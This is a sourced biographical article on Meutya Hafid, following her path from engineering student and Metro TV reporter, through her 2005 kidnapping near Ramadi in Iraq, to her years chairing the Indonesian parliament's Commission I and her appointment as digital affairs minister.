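# Meutya Hafid: from television journalist to Indonesia's digital minister

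## Who is Meutya Hafid, and how did an engineering student become a television reporter?

Meutya Viada Hafid (born 3 May 1978) is an Indonesian politician and former television journalist. President Prabowo Subianto appointed her Minister of Communication and Digital Affairs on 21 October 2024. She still held the office on 6 December 2026, when she was pressing for more family education on safe internet use (Antara News, *Minister pushes for family education on safe internet use*, 2026). Her ministry is known as Komdigi, and the Indonesian press usually calls her Meutya.

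Meutya Hafid studied engineering in Sydney, graduated in 2001 and returned to Jakarta, where she spent about eight years as a journalist at the news channel Metro TV. In February 2005 gunmen seized her, her cameraman and their driver near the Iraqi city of Ramadi and freed them six days later, according to the dates in *Iraq* (2005), a record kept by the Committee to Protect Journalists. In 2007 she published a memoir and won an Australian journalism award. She has sat in parliament for the Golkar party since 2010 and chaired the committee on defence, foreign affairs and communications from 2019 to 2024, according to the official biography in *H.E. Ms. Meutya Hafid*, a speaker page for the telecommunications trade fair MWC Barcelona.

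### Indonesia after Soeharto

President Soeharto ruled Indonesia for 32 years and resigned in May 1998, after days of protest and unrest in Jakarta and other regions. Golkar, his political organisation, survived his fall and has competed in free elections since. Indonesia's national legislature, the House of Representatives (Dewan Perwakilan Rakyat, or DPR), divides its work among numbered commissions. Commission I, which Meutya later chaired, covers defence, foreign affairs, intelligence, and communications and information, so the same legislators oversee both the armed forces and broadcasting policy.

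Soeharto's fall in 1998 changed a great deal for Indonesian journalists. Under his rule, the military telephoned newsrooms to complain, and the newsrooms took the calls as threats. An Indonesian television reporter described this practice in Human Rights Watch's *Aceh Under Martial Law* (2003), adding that it had disappeared after 1998 but had recently returned. CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2004* says the press had "flourished" overall since Soeharto's fall, but it also reports serious setbacks. In January 2004, a Jakarta court ordered the daily *Koran Tempo* to pay a businessman US$1 million for defamation. In September, another court sentenced the chief editor of its sister magazine, *Tempo*, to a year in prison, and he was still appealing at the end of the year.

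Almost all the media companies working in this freer climate dated from the Soeharto years, as the journalist Andreas Harsono pointed out in Nieman Reports' *Media Bias in Covering the Tsunami in Aceh*. Metro TV was an exception, since it went on air at about the time Meutya was finishing her degree. It was Indonesia's first 24-hour news channel, according to University of Sydney's *voice of the people* (2016), and in February 2005 it was still the only one, according to an alert from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders that IFEX (2005) circulated. One of its owners was Surya Paloh, a businessman and politician who founded the NasDem party in 2011. Reporters Without Borders mentioned his stake in another bulletin from the same week, which the blogger duckdaotsu (2005) copied in *indonesia journalists seized in iraq*.

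### Jakarta, Singapore and Sydney

Meutya attended schools in Jakarta, including the state high school SMA Negeri 8, and then Crescent Girls' School in Singapore. EveryPolitician, a database that takes its entries from Wikidata, lists her as studying in Singapore from 1993 to 1996 and at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney from 1996 to 2000. The university says she studied there for five years and graduated in 2001. Both accounts could be right if she finished her courses at the end of 2000 and received her degree a few months later.

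Hafid studied manufacturing engineering at UNSW on a scholarship from Indonesia's Ministry of Research and Technology. When she returned to Sydney in 2007, she told the university in an interview for *Graduating to the front line* that she had always loved physics and maths and had intended to make a career in engineering.

The scholarship ended in her third year because of the economic turmoil of the time, she said in *Winner of the 2024 Alumni of the Year Award* (2024), a profile by Australia Awards in Indonesia, the Australian government's scholarship programme. If she started in 1996, her third year was 1998, when the Asian financial crisis had wrecked the Indonesian economy and Soeharto fell. She took a part-time job at a fast-food chain. She said it was hard but "very enriching", because it showed her how Australians lived day to day and pushed her to make friends. She did not say who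 paid her tuition fees after that.

How she got from engineering to journalism is a story she has told at least twice, and the tellings differ.

The 2024 profile describes May 1998 as the turning point, when Indonesia's government collapsed while she was in Sydney. She found too little news of it on Australian television and in Australian newspapers, and internet access was limited. "That got me thinking about what I could do professionally," she said. She also volunteered as an announcer for Voice of Indonesia, a campus radio station, where her first interview was with the Indonesian singer Katon Bagaskara. She was a big fan of his and was excited to interview him. "That's when I knew that I wanted to be a journalist," she said.

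In UNSW's 2007 version, she also started in journalism in Sydney in the late 1990s, but UNSW placed this in a community in the city's eastern suburbs and did not mention a campus station. It may well be the same radio work, since UNSW's main campus is in the eastern suburbs. In this version, though, she still expected to become an engineer when she graduated. She "fell into journalism" only after returning to Indonesia, partly to catch up on what had happened there since 1998.

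Both versions mention the shortage of news from home and her first broadcasting experience in Sydney, but they differ on whether she had chosen her career before she left Australia. The earlier version is probably more reliable, because she gave it about six years after graduating, when she was a working reporter with no political career to explain. The later one comes from a profile celebrating an award, which dates her journalism prize to 2005 and her memoir to 2017, though both belong to 2007. People also tend to remember gradual career choices as more deliberate than they were. Most likely, student radio gave her a taste for broadcasting, and she chose it as a career later, when a job turned up.

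### First years at Metro TV

A friend encouraged her to apply to Metro TV, then a new channel, and it hired her. Her own accounts mention no experience beyond volunteer radio, but the channel may not have minded. Marissa Anita, another Indonesian who studied in Sydney, had an offer from Metro TV two months after graduating, and the University of Sydney's profile of her says the channel made little allowance for beginners. Her case is similar, though one other recruit doesn't establish a hiring policy.

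According to Australia Awards in Indonesia, Meutya's career "took off almost immediately", and earlier sources partly support this. In February 2005, about four years after she graduated, her editor-in-chief described her as both a reporter and a presenter. By October 2007 she was anchoring the prime-time programmes *Top Nine News*, *Today's Dialogue* and *Metro Hari Ini*, according to the Australian Embassy in Indonesia's *Meutya Hafid Wins Australian Press Award* (2007).

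Before she became an anchor, Hafid reported from conflict areas inside Indonesia, of which her profiles name only Aceh. The province, at the northern end of Sumatra, is rich in oil and gas, and the Free Aceh Movement, known as GAM, had been fighting for its independence since 1976. On 19 May 2003 the government put Aceh under martial law and renewed the war. By October the military had counted more than 900 rebels, 66 soldiers and police, and over 300 civilians dead, but no independent observer was able to check those figures.

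The only evidence for Meutya's part in covering this war is one sentence in the 2024 profile, written 21 years afterwards, which gives no dates or place names and doesn't describe anything she broadcast. The conditions in which any Metro TV reporter worked there that year are much better documented, because Human Rights Watch conducted more than a hundred interviews about the war, many of them with journalists.

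Indonesian reporters could either join the military's embedding programme or travel independently, and it is not known which Meutya did. The programme borrowed from the American one in Iraq and began with training in West Java. One newspaper journalist remembered four days of training, during which officers told the trainees to feel the unity of the Indonesian state "at heart". After that, embedded reporters depended on their unit for everything. Another embedded reporter would hear of civilian deaths by text message, ask to go and look, and be told to "drop the news". From June 2003, independent travel required written permission from the martial law authorities, and one reporter also had to check in with the military at each new place. Villagers were afraid to talk to either kind of journalist.

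The work was dangerous. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted seven incidents in one week of May 2003 in which unidentified men shot at clearly marked press vehicles. In June, the body of Mohamad Jamaluddin, a cameraman for the state channel TVRI who had been missing for almost a month, was found in a river with the hands bound. At the end of that month, GAM kidnapped a crew from RCTI, the largest private channel. The reporter, Ersa Siregar, died that December in a gun battle between the army and the rebels holding him. His cameraman, Fery Santoro, remained captive until May 2004.

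Metro TV also had trouble with the army. A radio journalist told Human Rights Watch that a few days into martial law, the channel showed a person in a GAM T-shirt putting out a fire at a school. People were too frightened to say who was burning down schools in Aceh, so footage of an apparent rebel fighting the flames was awkward for the government's side. According to the radio journalist, Brigadier General Bambang Dharmono spent the night shouting at Metro TV's journalists, and the next day the channel showed soldiers teaching children the national anthem. The radio journalist had no doubt that the shouting led to the second broadcast. The account is anonymous and comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with other evidence. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported that same month that military officials had warned Metro TV and the Acehnese newspaper *Serambi Indonesia* over coverage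 they considered favourable to GAM.

Other newsrooms also deferred to the military. A producer at the private channel SCTV said staff began calling General Dharmono to ask whether they could show particular footage. In June 2003, SCTV parted with another producer, Dandhy Dwi Laksono, who had broadcast an interview with an Acehnese man describing torture by soldiers in the 1990s. Dandhy said he was dismissed for his reporting on the military, while SCTV said his contract had expired. Meutya, then in her mid-twenties and two or three years into her career as a reporter, would have had good reason to notice these events.

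Her second assignment in Aceh is better documented. On 26 December 2004 an undersea earthquake sent a tsunami over the coast, killing at least 115,000 people in Indonesia, including almost half the staff of *Serambi Indonesia*. The government, which had kept foreign journalists out of the province, now let them in. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' annual survey, *Attacks on the Press in 2005* (2006, copy on Refworld), local and foreign media had "unprecedented access", although intelligence officers kept harassing reporters who asked about the war.

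Meutya spent two weeks there covering the aftermath of the tsunami, according to a Reporters Without Borders bulletin of 18 February 2005. The bulletin stated this as a plain fact within two months of the disaster, and the two weeks must fall between the tsunami and the end of January. It also quoted Metro TV's editor-in-chief, Don Bosco, calling her "very professional and courageous". He was speaking three days after she vanished in Iraq, when any editor would have praised her, so his words are weak evidence of how good her reporting was.

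Her own reports from those two weeks are harder to find. Metro TV covered the disaster on a huge scale, and the moment viewers may still remember is when her colleague Najwa Shihab wept during a live report, as the Indonesian media-monitoring group Remotivi recalled. The channel's appeal, *Indonesia Menangis* ("Indonesia Weeps"), raised 40 billion rupiah in less than a week.

Harsono, who was in Banda Aceh that January, thought much less of the coverage from the capital. Local journalists told him that soldiers were still beating and killing Acehnese, and that such stories went unpublished. Yet when an army captain beat up a well-known activist from Jakarta, the story made the front page of *Kompas*, the country's largest newspaper. Hotli Simanjuntak, a photojournalist living in Aceh, said it mattered only to "the parachuting journalists from Jakarta". Harsono blamed a narrow nationalism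 among leading editors, and quoted RCTI's news director telling a seminar that journalists should be "red-and-white first", a reference to the colours of the Indonesian flag. He did not discuss Metro TV or Meutya, and her reports may have been better than most, but a two-week posting from a Jakarta newsroom is the kind of journalism he was criticising.

Metro TV gave her little time at home afterwards. By 31 January 2005 she was in Iraq with Budiyanto, a cameraman about ten years older who had been covering the war since 2003.

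## What happened to her in Iraq in 2005, and what followed from it?

Gunmen seized Meutya and Budiyanto at the start of their second trip to Iraq in early 2005. On the first, they spent two weeks covering the January parliamentary election and then withdrew to Amman, Jordan, according to a Reporters Without Borders bulletin that duckdaotsu copied. Metro TV then asked them to go back for Ashura, one of the most important events in the Shiite calendar, in the holy city of Karbala, south of Baghdad. Station officials said Ashura was the assignment, according to CPJ's *Gunmen seize Indonesian TV journalists* (2005).

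The two trips explain why sources disagree about what she was doing there. Hariyadi reported for the Catholic news agency AsiaNews, in *Indonesia unites in demanding the liberation of its hostages in Iraq*, that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono said she had gone to cover the election. That was true, but she was on the road because of Ashura when the gunmen stopped her. She had already reported from Baghdad, and a photograph in The Irish Times' *Two Indonesian reporters released in Iraq* shows her there before the kidnapping.

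The dates of the first trip don't quite fit together. Reporters Without Borders put her arrival at 31 January, the day after Iraqis voted, so she may have covered the count and not the polling. If she then stayed two full weeks, she would have had about one night in Amman, so "two weeks" is probably a round figure.

### The road to Ramadi

On Tuesday 15 February, the two journalists were driving from Amman towards Baghdad in a rented car with a Jordanian driver, Ibrahim Abdel Khader. They phoned Metro TV from the highway, but nobody heard from them after midday.

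The first reports were second-hand. The car's owner told Indonesian officials that an armed group had stopped it near Ramadi, an insurgent stronghold about 70 miles west of Baghdad. According to an IFEX alert (2005), a witness described armed men in Iraqi army uniforms. The Indonesian foreign ministry's spokesman, Marty Natalegawa, repeated that detail.

The captives gave a different account after they were freed. They told Metro TV by telephone that three men, one carrying an assault rifle, had abducted them while they were refuelling, according to an Associated Press report cited in CPJ's *Iraqi journalist reportedly abducted* (2005). Their account deserves more trust than the witness's, since they were there and the witness was unnamed. The men may still have worn uniforms, since press reports of the captives' account don't mention their clothing.

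Meutya asked the men whether they supported Saddam Hussein, the president overthrown by the American-led invasion. They said they were "working for Islam", according to an agency report in China Daily, *3 hostages freed by rebels enter Jordan* (2005).

The foreign ministry dated the kidnapping to 15 February, and CPJ (2005) kept that date in the case record it posted a month later. Some biographies mistakenly give 18 February, probably because that was the Friday when the ministry announced the disappearance and the captors' video came out. The profile by Australia Awards in Indonesia also describes the pair as travelling to Jordan, when they were coming from it.

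### The video and the threat

Associated Press Television News received the video anonymously. It showed Meutya, in a black headscarf and parka, and Budiyanto squinting in bright sunlight and holding up their passports and Metro TV badges, with a gunman on either side. A voice off camera said the group was investigating why they were in Iraq and asked the Indonesian government to explain. "Otherwise we will kill them," the voice added, according to the translation in Fox News' *Video shows kidnapped reporters*. In Hariyadi's milder version, the captors said they would not be responsible for the hostages' security if Jakarta failed to respond. The explicit threat is better attested because Fox News quoted the statement, while Hariyadi paraphrased it.

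The group called itself Jaish al-Mujahideen, the Army of Warriors. Al Jazeera, the Qatari satellite channel that also showed the hostages, described it as previously unknown. Fox News gave the name as the Mujahedeen in Iraq and found one earlier sign of it, a statement circulated in Ramadi in March 2004. The Indonesian government therefore had little information for judging whether the group would carry out its threat.

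Insurgents began targeting foreigners for abduction in April 2004. By 18 February 2005, according to CPJ, armed groups had kidnapped at least 23 journalists besides the two Indonesians. Four days later CPJ's total was 26, after militants in Mosul took Raeda Wazzan, an Iraqi television journalist, and her ten-year-old son on the day Meutya went free. Reporters Without Borders had counted only 15 kidnapped journalists, even though its count went back to March 2003, so the two organisations must have used different criteria.

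Estimates of how often such kidnappings ended in death varied even more. Fox News reported more than 190 foreigners abducted in a year and more than 30 killed, or about one in six. VOA's *Two Indonesian Journalists Freed by Captors in Iraq* put the abductions at more than 120 and the share killed at a third or higher. Survivors could be held for months. The French reporter Florence Aubenas, who had disappeared in January, came home in June after more than five months in captivity, according to CPJ's *French journalist, Iraqi interpreter freed after five months in captivity* (2005).

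Indonesians had reason to hope for a better outcome. In October 2004 another group, the Islamic Army in Iraq, had kidnapped two Indonesian women working as maids and released them within days. But in August 2004 gunmen had shot an Indonesian engineer dead in an ambush in Mosul, according to Reuters' *Jakarta receives unconfirmed report that two Indonesian journalists have been seized* (2005).

### Jakarta answers

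Yudhoyono, who had been president for four months, called a press conference in the early hours of Saturday 19 February, shortly after Al Jazeera aired its footage, according to an AFP report in the Sunday Observer, *Appeals for release of journalists held in Iraq* (2005). Al Jazeera's story about his appeal has a timestamp equivalent to 3.47 a.m. in Jakarta. He said the two were only doing their work as journalists and had no part in the conflict, which directly answered the captors' question. He also made his appeal on Al Jazeera, where the captors were more likely to see it.

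Meutya's mother also made an appeal on the radio that day, speaking as one Muslim to others. So did Hidayat Nur Wahid, who chaired the People's Consultative Assembly, and Abu Bakar Bashir, a cleric then in jail, whom prosecutors accused of being the spiritual guide of the militant group Jemaah Islamiah. Bashir's support may have had some influence on Iraqi insurgents, since the Islamic Army in Iraq had earlier demanded his release.

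General Syamsir Siregar, the head of Indonesian intelligence, visited Abdurrahman Wahid and asked him to use his contacts in Baghdad to reach the kidnappers. Wahid, widely known as Gus Dur, had studied there as a young man. He had been president from 1999 to 2001 and had led Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's largest Muslim organisation.

The government sent a crisis team to Amman the same day, and Metro TV's part-owner Surya Paloh went too. Paloh defended the decision to send the journalists to Iraq, saying he wanted his station to have independent coverage. That is a reasonable aim for a news channel, but sending them along that road in a rented car may still have been too risky.

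### Free on Monday, across the border on Tuesday

On Monday 21 February, a member of the Association of Muslim Scholars, an influential Sunni body, announced in Ramadi that the captors had freed the Indonesians. *Indonesian Journalists Freed in Iraq* (2005), an Al Jazeera report carried by IslamWeb, adds that the association planned to bring them to its headquarters in Baghdad. They headed for Jordan instead, and Meutya phoned the Indonesian embassy in Amman to say they were on their way out.

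A second video showed them shaking hands with a masked man, who read out a statement saying the group was releasing them "without any conditions and ransom". He cited Muslim brotherhood, Indonesia's opposition to the occupation and the goodwill the captives had shown. In a separate written statement, the group said it was satisfied about their identity and apologised to the Indonesian people.

There was probably no ransom. The kidnappers said there was none, Metro TV's editor-in-chief, Don Bosco, also said the release was unconditional, and no report from that week mentions a payment. But nobody outside the negotiations could check the kidnappers' claim, and governments and employers often have reasons to keep a payment quiet.

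Iraq had closed the border for Ashura, so the two journalists and their driver waited on the Iraqi side until Tuesday 22 February. Photographs from that afternoon show Meutya and Budiyanto waving after a press conference at the embassy in Amman. The three said their captors had treated them well and had not touched or harmed them. In 2007, Meutya told UNSW about a cave in the desert and the prospect of beheading, and said, "I thought it was the end of my life." These accounts can both be true if the captives were threatened with death but not physically harmed.

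Sources also differ on how long she was held. From 15 to 21 February is six days, or 144 hours. The title of Meutya's memoir gives 168 hours, or seven days, as did UNSW. She may have counted until she was safely in Jordan on Tuesday 22 February, or included both the first and the last calendar day. Australia Awards in Indonesia wrote that the captors released her after four days. No starting date in the 2005 reports supports that, but counting from 18 February, when the news broke, would give four.

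### Who or what freed them?

Several people took or received credit for the release. Meutya and her fellow captives thanked President Yudhoyono in Amman for helping to arrange it, and in 2007 she still attributed their survival to his personal intervention. The sequence of events gives her view some support, because the captors demanded an explanation from Jakarta, Yudhoyono supplied one within hours, and the captors freed the hostages two days later. But she was held in a cave and could observe little of the negotiations, so she would have learned most of what she knew about them afterwards, presumably much of it from officials.

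Don Bosco gave another explanation on the day of the release. He told Reporters Without Borders that appeals by Metro TV, which Al Jazeera broadcast, and by Iraqi Muslim scholars had won the captives' freedom, according to an IFEX alert (2005). He was praising his own station, so his claim about its appeals deserves some skepticism. The scholars' influence is more plausible, because a member of their association in Ramadi knew about the release before the Indonesian government could confirm it, which suggests a line of communication with the captors. The government, whose embassy in Baghdad was closed, was also working with Iraqi religious leaders.

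In the academic article *Gus Dur and the Deliverance of Meutya Hafid and Budiyanto in 2005*, Mubarok and Kurniawan (2022) argued that the negotiation succeeded because of Abdurrahman Wahid's legitimacy. Husni Mubarok was a master's student in international relations at the University of Indonesia, and Yandry Kurniawan was a lecturer in the same department.

Mubarok and Kurniawan used a framework from the negotiation scholar Guy Olivier Faure, which divides the legitimacy of talks with terrorists into six parts: the issues open to negotiation, the structure of the situation, the steps of the negotiation, the demonising of the other side, the media and public opinion, and the effectiveness of negotiating. They filled in each part using documents and two interviews conducted in January 2022. They identified the issue, for example, as brotherhood among Muslims, and the structure as a kidnapping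 by a group with few channels of communication in a country that had lost control of its territory. For the steps, they wrote that Wahid appealed in Arabic on Al Jazeera, contacted religious and political leaders in the Middle East, and finally went to Iraq by way of Amman.

This is a useful description of what Wahid may have done, but it can't show that his efforts caused the release. The framework sorts events under headings, and nearly any mediator's work could be sorted the same way, even if the mediator failed. Mubarok and Kurniawan assumed in their research question that Wahid succeeded and asked only why. To separate his influence from the president's, they would have needed evidence from the captors, a record of who reached them and when, or at least a comparison with similar cases. They had none of these, and they didn't discuss Yudhoyono's appeal. Their interviewees were also remembering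 events from 17 years before.

Wahid made a smaller claim at the time. *Great joy for the release of two Indonesian hostages* (Hariyadi, 2005) describes him as "a person having been contacted by the government" who was delighted by the news. Friends in Iraq had sent the first footage of the release to his circle, so he did have contacts there. But Hariyadi mentioned no journey to Iraq, and there was hardly time for one between Siregar's visit and the release.

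Wahid thought the kidnapping was a "miscalculation" and that the captors might have taken the Indonesians for Shiites. This makes some sense, since Mubarok and Kurniawan describe the group as Sunni and the journalists were on their way to cover a Shiite festival. Bosco had also guessed at mistaken identity before the video appeared. The maids' kidnapping in 2004 is consistent with this explanation. Their captors beat them at first but treated them well once they said they were Indonesian Muslims and recited the Koran, according to the UPI report in TribLive's *Indonesian hostages return home* (2004). Hariyadi credited Wahid with that release too, but the women's account suggests that their religion and nationality had already changed how the captors saw them.

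The most likely explanation is that the captors suspected the journalists of working for the other side, learned that they were Muslims from a country that had opposed the invasion and refused to send troops, and saw little to gain from killing them. The group's statements fit this, though it had an interest in presenting the release as principled. Yudhoyono, Metro TV, the Iraqi scholars and Wahid all delivered much the same message, partly through the same television channel. Any of them may have decided the outcome, and the president was the one the captors had asked to hear from. The available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

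### The memoir and the awards

Meutya considered leaving journalism after Iraq. She told UNSW that she stayed because ordinary people had given her so much support and she thought she could achieve more in the profession. She also said the ordeal had left her determined to campaign for journalists' safety, a subject she returned to as a legislator. In 2007 this was still an intention, and there is no mention in the interview of any organisation or campaign she had joined.

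Her memoir, *168 Jam dalam Sandera* ("168 Hours as a Hostage"), was published in September 2007 by Hikmah in Jakarta. Yudhoyono wrote the introduction, and Bosco, Natalegawa and even Bashir contributed to the book. Their contributions make it a record of the rescue effort as well as the captivity, but also mean that several people with a stake in the story helped tell it. Mubarok and Kurniawan list the memoir among their references but don't cite it in their argument, although it is the fullest account by someone the captors held.

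In October 2007, the Australian Embassy in Indonesia announced Meutya as the first Indonesian winner of the Elizabeth O'Neill Journalism Award. Australia Awards in Indonesia dates the award to 2005, which is impossible because it commemorates a press attaché at the embassy in Jakarta who died in a plane crash in Yogyakarta on 7 March 2007. The error is probably due to the profile moving straight from the kidnapping to the prize. The profile also misdates the book. It says she won an Australian alumni award for journalism and media "the following year", which is correct counting from 2007, since she received that award in February 2008.

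The embassy's announcement of her O'Neill award doesn't mention the kidnapping. The ambassador, Bill Farmer, praised her as a hard-working and professional journalist with an excellent record. The award was meant to build links between Australian and Indonesian media, and her Australian degree and prime-time audience made her well suited to it. The other candidates included two of her Metro TV colleagues and journalists from *Kompas* and *The Jakarta Post*.

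Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) and the Australia-Indonesia Institute paid for the prize, a three-week programme in Australia for the Indonesian winner and in Indonesia for the Australian winner. The first Australian winner was Joanna McCarthy of Radio Australia. The award still existed in 2024, when its Australian recipient, Hamish Macdonald, met Communications Minister Meutya in Jakarta, according to a photograph caption in DFAT's *Testimonials from Elizabeth O'Neill Journalism Award recipients*.

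### Her views in 2008

In February 2008, before she joined a political party, she discussed what she had learned on the Australian programme in a long interview with Wahyuana, a Jakarta journalist who wrote for the Common Ground News Service. *Unknown, therefore unloved* (Wahyuana, 2008) reports that she spent part of her time in Australia talking to Jewish, Muslim and other minorities. She thought the government treated them equally but the majority often did not; for example, people insulted Muslim women for wearing the hijab. But minorities could complain publicly, take a case to a human rights body or go to court, and some police forces had units for building relations between communities. She thought Australia could serve as a multicultural model.

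Meutya was more critical of Indonesia. She said the media mentioned serious cases of discrimination only briefly before the public forgot them. Her example was the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community with few powerful allies. Groups that considered its beliefs deviant had recently attacked its mosques. She said the police had taken many Ahmadiyya followers "to safety", which left the attackers free to vandalise the buildings.

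She was more cautious about remedies. She called democracy one of the best ways to protect minorities but not the only one, and wanted citizens to balance their rights with responsibilities. She also put some trust in religious values, arguing that no religion teaches aggression against minorities. The attackers in her example had claimed to be defending Islamic doctrine, so that argument needed more support than she gave it.

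She had also visited Israel and the Palestinian territories at the invitation of the Australia/Israel & Jewish Affairs Council, an Australian Jewish organisation. The trip was unusual for a well-known Indonesian television journalist because Indonesia had no diplomatic relations with Israel. She came back struck by how much individual Jews and Muslims depended on each other. She said that Palestinian workers built many Israeli houses, and that several Palestinian journalists she met preferred to live and work in Tel Aviv. She also watched a dialogue involving the former Israeli prime minister Shimon Peres and the mayor of Ramallah, and felt that both wanted peace.

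She formed these impressions as a guest on an organised visit, and the published interview doesn't go into the occupation or the inequality between an Israeli homeowner and a Palestinian labourer. She was more convincing about journalism. She blamed the estrangement between the Muslim world and the West partly on groups on both sides that provoked conflict for their own purposes, and she wanted the media to counter them with fair and accurate information about each side.

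## How did she enter parliament, and what did she do as chair of Commission I?

Meutya first stood for the DPR in April 2009, about a year after her interview with Wahyuana. She ran for Golkar in North Sumatra I, a ten-seat district that covers the cities of Medan and Binjai and two neighbouring regencies. She had gone to school in Jakarta and Singapore, so her main advantage there was probably that voters knew her from television.

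She has said she entered politics because Jusuf Kalla, who was Indonesia's vice president and chaired Golkar until late 2009, wanted more women in it. He also had a practical reason to recruit women, because a new election law required them to make up at least 30 percent of each party's candidates. Kalla's encouragement may well have decided the matter, but Meutya also had a link to Golkar through Surya Paloh, her mentor at Metro TV, who chaired the party's advisory council at the time.

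Golkar won one seat in the district, and it went to Burhanuddin Napitupulu.

### Binjai and the vacant seat

Meutya next ran for deputy mayor of Binjai. Dhani Setiawan Isma, the candidate for mayor, announced their ticket in front of thousands of supporters on 17 February 2010. Golkar, President Yudhoyono's Democratic Party and several smaller parties backed them.

They lost and challenged the result in the Constitutional Court, alleging that officials had cut their total from 22,287 votes to 22,087 during the count. They also objected that officials had thrown out many ballots with two symmetrical holes. Indonesians voted by punching a hole in the ballot, and could easily punch it twice if they didn't unfold it fully. Meutya asked for a recount, but the court rejected the petition for insufficient evidence.

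The 200 missing votes were less than 1 percent of the pair's total, so they could have changed the outcome only in a very close race. The spoiled ballots might have mattered more if there were enough of them. The ruling means the pair failed to prove their case, which doesn't quite show that the count was clean.

Napitupulu died in March 2010, a month after the Binjai campaign began. Indonesia fills such vacancies by interim replacement, which gives the seat to the party's eligible candidate with the next most votes in the same district at the last election. Meutya was next in line and took her seat at the end of August. If she had won in Binjai, she would have had to choose between the two offices.

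She must have joined Golkar before the 2009 election, rather than in 2010, when she entered parliament. She could replace Napitupulu only because she had been on the party's list in 2009, and the election law required candidates to belong to the party that nominated them. Parties submitted their lists in 2008, so she probably joined that year.

### Choosing Golkar over Paloh

Paloh ran for the Golkar chairmanship in October 2009 and lost to the businessman Aburizal Bakrie. He then founded a mass organisation, the National Democrats, which Golkar politicians could join without leaving their party. Meutya was among those who joined. After the NasDem party was established in July 2011, Golkar gave its members until 11 August to choose between Golkar and NasDem.

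Meutya chose Golkar on the last day. She wrote on Twitter that it was not possible for her "to become a member of another political party". Her loyalty may have been sincere, but staying was also safe, because a legislator who changed parties lost their seat. Other Golkar figures left Paloh's organisation at the same time, including Ferry Mursyidan Baldan, though he later joined NasDem.

Paloh's son, Prananda Surya Paloh, has since won a seat for NasDem in Meutya's district in three consecutive elections. In 2014 he finished 1,001 votes ahead of her, according to the General Elections Commission's list of winners (KPU, 2014).

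### Three elections

Voters in DPR elections can choose an individual candidate. A party's total vote in a district determines how many seats it wins there, and its candidates with the most personal votes fill them. Meutya therefore competed against other Golkar candidates as well as other parties.

| Election | Meutya's votes | Rank among Golkar's candidates | Golkar's seats in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
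| 2014 | 45,232 | 1st | 1 |
| 2019 | 87,139 | 1st | 1 |
| 2024 | 147,004 | 2nd | 2 |

In 2014 Golkar put her second on its list, and she beat the candidate above her, though her personal vote was only the eighth-highest among the district's ten winners. In 2019 she was first on the list and nearly doubled her vote, according to KPU's *Daftar Calon Terpilih Anggota Dewan Perwakilan Rakyat Pemilihan Umum Tahun 2019*.

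The 2024 figure comes from KPU's *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1206 Tahun 2024* (2024). It was her best result, but Musa Rajekshah, a former deputy governor of North Sumatra and Golkar's provincial chairman, had also entered the race. He led her by only about 1,100 votes in an early count reported in VOI's *Counting The Latest KPU, Former North Sumatra Deputy Governor Musa Rajekshah Gets* (2024), but finished with 190,990, almost 44,000 more than she had. She stayed in parliament only because Golkar won more than one seat, after winning just one in each of the three previous elections.

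Her vote more than tripled in ten years. Some of that growth was general, since the vote for Sofyan Tan of the rival PDI-P, the district's most popular candidate in all three elections, also rose, from 113,716 to 279,334. But hers grew faster, and chairing a prominent commission for five years probably helped.

### What a commission chair can decide

Meutya's first leadership post came in October 2014, when she became a vice chair of the DPR's committee for inter-parliamentary cooperation. In early 2016 she exchanged posts with Tantowi Yahya, another Golkar legislator who had been a television presenter, and became a vice chair of Commission I. She held that post until April 2018, when a third Golkar member, Satya Widya Yudha, replaced her. Parties divide up these posts after an election, and each party decides which of its members will fill its share, as the exchange with Tantowi shows.

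She became chair of Commission I on 29 October 2019 and served until the parliamentary term ended on 1 October 2024. The commission had just over 50 members and dealt with bodies including the State Intelligence Agency, the cyber agency BSSN, the public broadcasters TVRI and RRI, and the Press Council.

A commission works on legislation, examines budgets and supervises the government. The chair presides over meetings, helps to set the agenda and usually speaks for the commission in public. But Meutya shared the leadership with four vice chairs, all from other parties, and had one vote like any other member. She couldn't dismiss a minister, but she could call one in and ask awkward questions on camera.

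The commission had limited power over appointments. The president needs the DPR's approval for a new commander of the armed forces, and Commission I questions the nominee. During Meutya's term the commission could have refused a nominee, but it never had a choice of candidates because President Joko Widodo sent only one at a time. He nominated Andika Perkasa in 2021, Yudo Margono in 2022 and Agus Subiyanto in 2023, and the DPR approved all three.

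### Did she produce 13 laws?

The official claim that Meutya "produced 13 laws" as chair overstates her role, even if the number is right, because no chair makes a law alone. Under Indonesia's constitution, the DPR and the president must both agree to a bill. A commission negotiates the text with ministers, usually through a smaller working committee, and the full DPR then votes on it.

The 13 laws include the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 and the second revision of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, which took effect in January 2024. Most of the others were probably treaty ratifications. Indonesia ratifies important agreements by passing a law, and a commission for defence and foreign affairs handles many of them. One example is the defence cooperation agreement with Singapore, which the two governments signed in April 2007 and the DPR approved only in December 2022.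 Ratification laws matter, but they are short and diplomats settle the substance before legislators see it, so a count of 13 that includes them is a poor measure of how much law the commission wrote.

Even on the two major laws, the DPR's chief negotiator was Abdul Kharis Almasyhari of the Islamist party PKS, not Meutya. He led the working committee on both. He had chaired Commission I before her and stayed on as one of her vice chairs.

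#### Personal data protection

The government sent the data protection bill to the DPR in January 2020, and negotiations lasted more than two and a half years. The main dispute was about who would enforce it. The Ministry of Communication and Informatics wanted to control the regulator, while Commission I wanted an independent body because the law would also apply to government agencies, which had leaked a great deal of data.

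Neither side got everything it wanted. The law leaves it to the president to set up an agency that answers to the president, so the regulator is outside the ministry but not independent of the government.

The DPR passed the bill on 20 September 2022, a few weeks after a hacker using the name Bjorka offered to sell what appeared to be 1.3 billion SIM card registration records. The leak added to the pressure to finish the bill, though the two sides had already agreed on most of the text. The law requires organisations to report a data breach within three days and allows fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue. It gave them two years to comply, until October 2024, the month Meutya became the minister responsible for the law.

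The personal data law is the strongest item in her legislative record. Indonesia previously had only scattered rules on personal data, and her commission held out for a better regulator than the ministry had offered. Her own contribution is harder to measure, since Almasyhari ran the detailed talks and the government wrote the first draft.

#### The Electronic Information and Transactions Law

The second law is more controversial. Indonesia passed the original in 2008, mainly to regulate electronic commerce, but officials, companies and private individuals soon began using its defamation clause against their critics, including journalists. The DPR first softened it in 2016, when Meutya was a vice chair of Commission I. The government proposed another revision in December 2021, and the DPR passed it two years later.

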